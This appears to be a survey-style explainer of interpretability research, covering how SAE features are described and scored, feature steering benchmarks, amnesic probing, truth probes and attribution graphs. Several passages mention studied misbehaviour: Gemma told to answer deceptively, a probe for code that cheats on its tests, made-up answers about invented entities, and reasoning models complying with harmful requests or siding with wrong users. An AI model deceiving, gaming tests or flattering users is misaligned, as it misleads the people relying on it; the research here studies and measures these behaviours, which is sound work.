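*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual method for naming features MaxAct. Researchers run a large collection of texts through the network, record where each feature is most active, and give the top examples to another language model, which writes a short description. Neuronpedia, a public website, has such descriptions for many SAE features.

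One feature in the paper is most active on sentences about business and financial competition, so MaxAct would label it as a business feature. But amplifying it made the model produce more text about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

The mismatch makes sense in a network that predicts the next token. Text that ends in "a bidding" is about business, but the next word is likely to be "war". A feature that detects "a bidding" and promotes "war" is useful even though its triggers and effects belong to different topics.

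The blog post about the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives a similar example from Gemma-2 2B. The feature is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens most associated with its output include "week", "day" and "year". The feature seems to help the model write phrases like "election year". A researcher who knew only the words that activate this feature might expect steering with it to produce text about politics.

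### Descriptions from the output side

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two methods that start from a feature's effects. The first, VocabProj, uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step to a vector from earlier in the network to get a score, or logit, for every token. VocabProj does this with the feature's decoder direction:

w = W_U LayerNorm(d_i).

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling step before it. The vector w has one entry per token. A language model receives the 50 tokens with the highest entries and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description from them.

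VocabProj doesn't run the network. It skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it can be wrong if those layers transform the feature's contribution. The second method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs the network on 32 random passages with the feature fixed at a high value and averages the change in each token's logit. The description then comes from the tokens whose logits changed most.

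By the paper's estimate, describing all the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B with MaxAct takes about 140 times as much computation as with VocabProj and almost 400 times as much as with TokenChange, even if MaxAct uses only a modest sample of text.

### Testing descriptions on both sides

The researchers evaluated each description separately as an account of the feature's triggers and of its effects.

For the input-based evaluation, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output-based evaluation, the researchers amplified the feature while the network continued openings such as "I think", then repeated this separately for two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched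 the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed, for SAEs trained on the residual stream of three models. "Combined evidence" means one language model was given the raw data from all three methods, and "joined descriptions" means the researchers put the three finished descriptions side by side.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B, input | Gemma-2 2B, output | Llama-3.1 8B, input | Llama-3.1 8B, output | GPT-2 small, input | GPT-2 small, output |
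|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| Combined evidence | 66.6 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| Joined descriptions | 57.7 | 66.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that input-based methods better describe what triggers a feature, while output-based methods better describe its effects. The Gemma-2 results fit this conclusion well. In the other two models, MaxAct, an input-based method, still described triggers best, but it was about as good as TokenChange at describing effects and slightly better than VocabProj. The 95% confidence intervals are about two to three points either way, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

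Combining the methods helped more consistently. In all three models, combined evidence did better on triggers than any single method, and joined descriptions did better on effects.

The mismatch was clearest in ordinary MLP neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which the researchers tested in the same way. MaxAct descriptions passed the input-based evaluation 85.6% of the time but the output-based one only 36.9% of the time, which is close to chance. VocabProj descriptions passed the output-based evaluation 45.8% of the time. A description can predict a unit's activations well and still tell us almost nothing about its effects.

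The input-based evaluation is also lenient, because the neutral sentences are unrelated to the description. The description "animals" would pass for a feature that responds only to one breed of dog. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends testing descriptions on similar texts that should not activate the feature.

### How often the two sides differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they covered different but compatible aspects, such as elections and years. For another 23%, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the same idea. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection.

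In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that a feature's triggers and effects often differ in meaning. They built an agent that describes a feature's triggers, its effects and the relation between them, and revises each description until it passes its own test. For example, one feature responds to words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Among features whose triggers and effects were both reliably described, the two had different meanings in 70.7% of cases. The earlier comparison found 59%, but the two studies used different methods and categories.

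Knowing a feature's effects can also help researchers find its triggers. Some SAE features look "dead" because no text in the collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 of these and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each feature promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled residual-stream features, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. One feature, which MaxAct could not name because it had no examples to work from, promoted words about games and players. It became active on a sentence about player agency and branching narratives.

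### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores instead of a description in words. Both scores use L, the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for that feature.

The *input score* measures how well L matches the feature's triggers. The researchers take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each where it is most active. If T is the set of these tokens,

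S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T).

The *output score* measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce a token from L. The model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," with and without the feature strongly amplified. For each run, let r be the rank of the highest-ranked token from L, p its probability, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Then

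P = (1 − r/|V|) p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(normal).

When a token ranks near the top of a large vocabulary, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the output score is roughly the increase in that token's probability.

The researchers illustrate the scores with two features:

| Feature | Top logit-lens tokens | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, number 9508 | forms of "primary" | 0.822 | 0.000005 |
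| Layer 22, number 8827 | forms of "hair" | 0 | 0.808 |

The "primary" feature is active when the text contains "primary". Amplifying it moderately didn't bring that word into the model's continuation of "She saw a". Amplifying it strongly made the model keep repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature therefore affects the output through the later layers, which predict what usually follows the word. Because the output score covers only tokens in L, it barely reflects this effect.

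When the researchers amplified the "hair" feature, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair, but when they amplified it too much, the model just repeated "hair". The feature's input score of 0 means that the tokens that activate it most are not forms of "hair", not that nothing activates it. Those tokens might be words that often come before "hair", just as words about business come before "war".

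### Early, middle and late layers

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features rarely scored high on both.

The definitions partly explain why. To score highly on both, a feature must respond to the same tokens that it promotes, but ordinary text rarely repeats a token immediately. The few features that scored highly on both often promoted a token that commonly appears with their trigger. One had "contact" at the top of L and "lenses" further down. It responded to "contact", and steering with it made the model write "lenses".

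Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, but this doesn't show that they do nothing. Both scores depend on L, and there may be no list of 20 tokens that captures what triggers a feature that represents something abstract, or what that feature does. Arad and colleagues suggest that the middle-layer features play intermediate roles.

### AxBench and the dispute over steering

In early 2025, SAEs looked like a poor tool for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced a benchmark that compares steering methods, and found that even simple baselines did better than SAEs. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it includes the target concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean,

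3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

so an answer has to do reasonably well on all three.

Arad and colleagues argued that the benchmark used the wrong features, because it selected them by descriptions of their triggers. They repeated the SAE experiment on Gemma-2 9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The table compares their results with scores that Wu and colleagues reported.

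| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their selected features with the original results. But their repeat without selection also scored higher than the original, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Compared with that repeat, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The average for selected features also excludes every concept whose feature failed the threshold, whereas the other methods were scored on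 all the concepts.

A separate test supports the claim that selecting features by output score matters. The researchers counted how often tokens from L appeared in steered text. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average from about 0.5 or 0.6 per continuation to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Selection helped even among late-layer features. But some improvement was expected because the output score and this test use the same list of tokens. The AxBench result is more independent because the judge rates the concept rather than the tokens.

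### Better selection without the output score

Jørgensen and Hansen obtained good results by selecting features mostly without evidence from the output side. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They also removed features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches.

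On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as the LoRA baseline on AxBench, but not as well as prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the output-score filter, performance fell only modestly. This surprised them because a feature that correlates with a topic doesn't necessarily cause the model to write about it.

This may be because Jørgensen and Hansen's labels describe whole posts. A post about baseball will probably stay on that topic, so a feature that is active throughout such posts is likely to promote baseball words too. The triggers and effects of a feature that responds to a single word, such as "primary", are less likely to match. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature and used simpler labels, which improved prompting as well.

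Other results give less support for selecting features by their activation statistics. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the kind of coefficients researchers use to find relevant features with the effects of small steering changes. For the features with the largest coefficients, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times the size of the steering effect. The coefficient had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. An attribution score did predict the steering effect.

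In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied steering with many features at once. Common methods rank features by how differently they respond to good and bad examples, then use the top k. The researchers found that using more features stopped helping after a point, and that partly random selections sometimes beat the top k. SAEs can split one concept among several similar features, some of which rank low because they are less active. Adding features whose directions resemble those of high-ranked ones usually helped, but often only slightly. In one of the larger gains, the success rate for making Llama-2 7B less toxic rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

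Researchers can also change what features are trained to do. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained features at each layer to predict the features of the next layer, and those at the final layer to reproduce the network's output probabilities. A standard SAE's training objective has no such connection to the output. In tests of sentiment and truthfulness on eight language models, the new features steered better than those of seven other methods in 15 of 16 comparisons. All the methods had to change the model's output probabilities by the same overall amount, so the advantage didn't come from stronger steering. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, steering with the new features changed the probability of positive sentiment by an average of 0.186, compared with 0.139 for a standard SAE.

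These results weaken the claim that SAEs are bad at steering, but prompting still scores far higher on AxBench and needs no access to activations. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage and think it is most useful in research, for testing whether a feature's label describes its effect.

### Effects that a list of words can miss

The output score measures a feature's effect only by the probability of one token out of 20, after one neutral opening. This suits a feature for "hair" but not one that tracks position in a sentence, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite as something vocabulary-based methods may struggle to describe. A feature that makes a model refuse dangerous requests could also score low, since a refusal can begin in many ways. Other features may act mainly by changing later features, an influence researchers can trace by linking features into graphs.

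A feature's effect after a single opening can also be unrepresentative. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts. Some features may have much the same effect everywhere, while the effects of others vary without any simple pattern. The war feature, for example, might do little after "In my experience," but a lot after "a bidding". The agent that Liu, Li and colleagues built therefore amplifies features in texts that already activate them. In their tests on AxBench, it selected better features for steering than the output score did.

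## How much of a truth probe the model itself uses

Researchers can test whether a network uses a probe's direction by ablating it, as they can with an SAE feature. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), using BERT, a model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

Elazar and colleagues studied six linguistic properties in BERT's final layer. For each one, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then measured how often BERT still gave the right word. BERT could see the word in this version of the test, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

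| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
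| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since removing them from some middle layers slightly reduced accuracy when the word was hidden.

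The last column is included because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors would ruin most predictions, whatever the deleted directions represented. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and found that random deletions did more damage than targeted ones for both grammatical relations and detailed part of speech. Their INLP results therefore gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

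Two other methods delete about one direction per label. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction between that label's average activation and the average for the other labels. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the labels. BERT still got 79% of words right after mean projection removed grammatical relations, and 87% after LEACE did, compared with 94% after deleting the same number of random directions. So BERT does use this information, but most of the original fall to 7% came from damage to other information.

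Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, distinguish two ways such an edit can fail. An edit is *complete* if it fully changes the property it targets, and *selective* if it leaves other properties alone. They measure both on a scale from 0 to 1, using separate probes trained on other data, and combine completeness C and selectivity S into

reliability = 2CS / (C + S).

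Researchers edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. No method was reliable at every layer, and methods that did better on one of the two scores tended to do worse on the other. Changing singular to plural was much more reliable than erasing the distinction.

### Splitting the probe into features

Amnesic probing treats everything a probe finds as a single unit. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe's direction affect the output. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and had it reply "True" or "False". A linear probe at layer 20 ranked a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time.

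In terms of the SAE's decoder directions d_i and feature activations z_i, the output of a probe with direction w is roughly

w·h ≈ Σ_i z_i (w·d_i).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways. *Probe alignment* is the size of w·d_i. *Output sensitivity* is the average size of ∂M/∂z_i, where

M = logit(True) − logit(False),

so it measures how much a small change in the feature would move the model towards one answer or the other.

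The two rankings overlapped only slightly, though more than expected by chance. They shared 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200, compared with about 0.6 and 2.4 expected by chance. The rank correlation was 0.10.

The researchers then removed groups of features by subtracting z_i d_i from the activation, and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings ("shared" features) flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for probe alignment flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. For shared features, the rate peaked at 31% with 96 removed and fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because some of the lower-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

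A flipped answer means little if the intervention has broken the model, so Tiwari and colleagues checked that the output was still "True" or "False", and it was in every case. Removing 16 shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation vector's length. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% but flipped fewer answers, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain why removing the shared features flipped more.

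That comparison is more informative than the one with random features, because most SAE features are inactive on any given text and removing them changes nothing. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5% when the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half.

### What the probe gets right

Removing the truth probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of Gemma's answers, so Gemma does use that direction, although the title *Decodability is Not Causality* could suggest otherwise. The other answers may have stayed the same because the model had other evidence for them, or because M shrank without changing sign.

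Another set of 16 features flipped almost as many answers as the whole direction. The researchers chose the features that best reproduced the probe's output, considering how active each feature was as well as its alignment.

| 16 features chosen by | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Both rankings (shared) | 12.1% | 0.05 |
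| Probe alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Output sensitivity alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chance | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features in the first row changed both the probe's output and the model's answers the most, and choosing them required no information about how the model's output responds. So the probe helped find features that affect behaviour. The method that failed ranked features by the probe's weights alone, ignoring how active they are and whether their contributions cancel out.

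### Flips towards "False"

When the model was instructed to deceive, removing 16 shared features lowered its accuracy on 800 statements from 40% to 33%. The removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The drop in accuracy implies that about 74 of these 90 changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, as the instruction required.

Tiwari and colleagues see the one-sided flips as a sign that the shared features cause the answer. The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the model originally answered "True" 710 times out of 800. If both answers had been equally likely to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would still have gone from "True" to "False". When the researchers removed 96 shared features, the average value of M fell from 2.28 to 0.10, which is better evidence of a push towards "False".

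These results come from one model, one layer and one task. Even within that task, the effect ranged from 24% of answers on Spanish–English translations to none on animal classes. The researchers also tried a probe for code that cheats on its tests, in Qwen3-8B, but the SAE preserved only 26% of that probe's signal. Removing SAE features hardly changed the original probe's predictions, so the researchers could learn little about this probe with the method.

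Other models and tasks show a similar gap between decoding and steering, but its size varies. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that stand for categories, such as being part of Japan, and tried to move items into another category by subtracting one direction and adding another. For animals and other organisms in Llama 3.2 3B, they could decode the category 90% of the time and steer it 65% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the rates were 80% and 12%. The Qwen model may use directions that the method didn't find.

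### Used but hard to decode

A property can also affect the output where a probe can barely decode it. In Huang and Chang's counting transformer, patching the shapes' positions changed the answer in the middle layers but not in the final layers, where probes decoded the count best.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention explains the mismatch. In the middle layers, attention may still carry information from the shapes' positions, so even a rough trace of the count there can influence the answer. By the final layers, attention seems to have stopped carrying information from those positions to the CLS token, which produces the answer, so an accurate count at a shape's position can't affect it. They call this explanation preliminary and did not test the attention connections directly.

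In one example of how the effect fades, they pasted two vectors from an image with four shapes into an image with one. The answer rose to 3 when they did this at layer 6 or 7 (counting from zero), but only to 2 at layer 8, and it stayed at 1 from layer 9 onwards. They saw the same general patterns in 20 pairs of images, all with the same network.

Elazar and colleagues had found something similar in BERT. When the word was hidden, removing information about its broad part of speech hurt BERT's predictions most around layer 3 and at the last layer, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network. A researcher who used probe accuracy to decide where to intervene would have overlooked layer 3.

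### Directions that detect and directions that control

Steering often assumes that the direction that detects a behaviour can also produce it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested this by measuring the angle θ between the two. For directions u and v of length 1,

cos θ = u·v,

which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

They first studied output format. When asked for JSON, a format for structured data, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped it in markers that display text as code. The researchers subtracted the unembedding vector for the marker from the one for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished runs with markers from runs without them. Adding it to layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer, while none of 100 random directions of the same size had any effect.

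The second behaviour was making up answers about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, yet the model gave made-up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented ones. The researchers built a control direction from words that begin refusals, such as "No" and "cannot", minus words that begin answers. They compared it with two detection directions:

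- The difference between average activations for invented and real names had a cosine of −0.06 with the control direction. Adding it made the model refuse less often.
- A direction built from cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus confident ones had a cosine of 0.12, or an angle of about 83°. Adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

Galeone and colleagues reject the idea that the angle between the detector and the control direction explains why format can be steered and made-up answers resist steering. The angle was 0° for format and 83° for made-up answers, but the format angle had to be 0° because the same vector served as both detector and control direction. When they built a format detector from activations instead, it was nearly perpendicular to the control direction, which still steered format perfectly.

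Many different directions can detect the same property. For example, the two detectors of invented names were almost perpendicular to each other. Tiwari and colleagues found the same problem with a different kind of truth probe. When they changed a training setting, the probe's accuracy stayed at 98% or higher, but the 30 SAE features with the largest weights could change almost completely. Because many directions can detect truth, the angle between one of them and a control direction can't settle whether the model uses the information that the probe detects.

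The cosine of 0.12 may also say little about the model. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and took this consistency as a sign of a real pattern. But the word lists behind the two directions overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of

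(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(2/5) × √(1/2)) ≈ 0.11.

Directions that control a behaviour vary in how well they also detect it. The format direction detected its behaviour almost perfectly, but the refusal direction ranked an invented name above a real one only about 70% of the time.

The researchers also rotated the token-based detector 15° towards the control direction. Adding the rotated direction raised refusals on a set of subtle invented facts from 13% to 60%, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. However, they compared this with no intervention, not with the unrotated detector. On an easier set of 20 questions, the rotated direction produced 18 refusals and the unrotated one 17, so there is little evidence that the rotation helped.

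### Behaviour that hasn't happened yet

A detector trained on finished answers may also identify a behaviour without helping to control it. It learns what the behaviour looks like once it is in the text, but a researcher has to intervene before that to change the behaviour.

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, studied this in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. They looked at six behaviours, including complying with harmful requests and siding with a user who is in the wrong. To estimate the probability of a behaviour at each step of the reasoning, they cut each response after every sentence, had the model finish it many times from there, and counted how often the behaviour followed.

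Linear probes trained on activations from all these steps predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on the final answers were much worse at predicting what the model would do. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning, and on the final answers the two kinds of probe did about equally well.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent future and past behaviour with different features. That is plausible, but activations during reasoning differ from those during an answer in many other ways, any of which could make a probe transfer badly.

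They then used the prediction probes to steer. At each step the model generated ten sentences, and they kept the one that the probe scored as most or least likely to lead to the behaviour. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this raised the share of answers that preferred a small immediate reward from 46% to 89%, or lowered it to 5%. This result doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction, because the chosen sentences could influence the rest of the response as any text would. An advantage of the method is that it doesn't edit the activations, so they all come from text that the model wrote.

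### Activations that the network never produces

When researchers do edit activations, they may create a state that no input would cause. The network's reaction to it might then reveal nothing about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example. A network receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes

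unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

It chooses class A if the three units add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
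| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit works both times, but for the first B it works only through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. A researcher who saw only the answers would wrongly think the edit had turned B into A by the usual route. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the output was still well formed, but that check would not catch this problem, because "A" is a normal answer.

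Grant and colleagues found that several common methods push activations outside their natural range, including reconstructing them with a sparse autoencoder and adding the difference between two average activations. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. Otherwise, it matters most for claims about the mechanism the network normally uses, and less if the researcher only wants to steer the output.

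Several controls help, though each covers only part of the problem:

- *Random directions of the same size* show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with random directions succeeded 0.14% of the time in the experiments by Sakata and colleagues, compared with 56% for the directions they had found. A random direction would not necessarily activate unit 3, however, so this control can miss a hidden route.
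- *Values from real runs*, as in Huang and Chang's patching, keep each transplanted part natural. The combination may still be new. If natural activations fill a circle of radius r, taking one coordinate from its rightmost point and the other from its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle.
- *Moving the edited activation back* towards natural ones can show whether the effect depended on leaving their range. In the example, the nearest point between the two natural A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is 0 and the effect disappears. But the network never produces that point either, so the result is hard to interpret.
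- *Testing in many contexts* can reveal side effects that one prompt hides. In an extended version of the example, the same edit leads to A in some contexts and to a third class in others.

Grant and colleagues also trained interventions to stay close to the average of real activations that have the intended properties. On artificial data, the interventions' distance from the natural distribution fell from 0.032 to 0.007. They were no less successful, and they worked better on classes outside the training set. The researchers warn that a smaller distance makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

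For the truth probe, the checks on output and size make it unlikely that general damage caused the flips, but they don't establish that Gemma ever reaches a similar state on its own. One way to test this would be to replace the shared features' values with values from real statements that the model answers differently, then measure how far the edited activations are from natural ones.

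## Two answers traced from prompt to output

Ablating a truth direction can show that the direction affects an answer, but not how the prompt activated it or which later features carried its effect. An attribution graph is a diagram meant to show these links for a single prompt. Its nodes are tokens, features and possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024.

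### Building the graph

The researchers first train a more interpretable substitute for the network's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input and can therefore stand in for the MLP. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_k lists the feature activations at layer k, the estimated MLP output at layer l is

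ŷ_l = Σ_{k≤l} W_{k→l} a_k.

As with an SAE, training reduces the error while favouring few active features. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

The substitute is too inaccurate to use alone. In an 18-layer research model, replacing every MLP with the CLT preserved the most likely next token on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. So the researchers build a corrected copy of the network for each prompt. They add back whatever the CLT missed, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also keep the attention patterns (how much each position draws on the others) and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The copy then matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. These corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two networks work in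 the same way.

In the copy, features affect one another linearly. If a_s is the activation of feature s, and w_{s→t} is the combined weight of its direct routes to feature t, the arrow from s to t has the value a_s w_{s→t}. The value of t before its activation threshold is the sum of its incoming arrows:

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}.

Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "capital" feature and −1 from an error node, for a total of 4. If the "Texas" feature were half as active, the total would be 2.5. The scores can predict this change because the total is a linear sum of its inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution scores generally can't predict such responses, but their theorem doesn't apply to linear models.

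A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers make all the arrows positive and scale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If P is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I.

For example, if "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 40% of the input to the output "Austin", the influence along that path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows.

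Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Finally, they change a group's activations in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas, or it might use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, and either method would produce the same answer.

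The graph contains an indirect route from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as direct connections between them. In the indirect route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features that promote capitals in general, and these two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". One late feature is typically active just before the word "Austin" but makes that word less likely.

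Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before intervening on them. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the general capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the general capital features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

They also traced the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The swap shows that the state features can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the direct route contributes when nobody intervenes.

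Some of the other checks are weaker. The interventions hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

Suppression also sets features to negative values, which they never have naturally, so Grant and colleagues' concern about unnatural activations applies. General damage to the model could explain why it stops outputting "Austin", but is unlikely to make it output "Sacramento".

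### Adding 36 and 59

Addition allows a more exact analysis because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record when each feature is active. On "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

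The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why such a step is needed. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly adds a separate contribution from each, so

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4).

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 and can't respond only to sums of 5. The network can instead have features for particular combinations, such as 6 with 9 and 7 with 8, and later features that group combinations whose sums have the same last digit.

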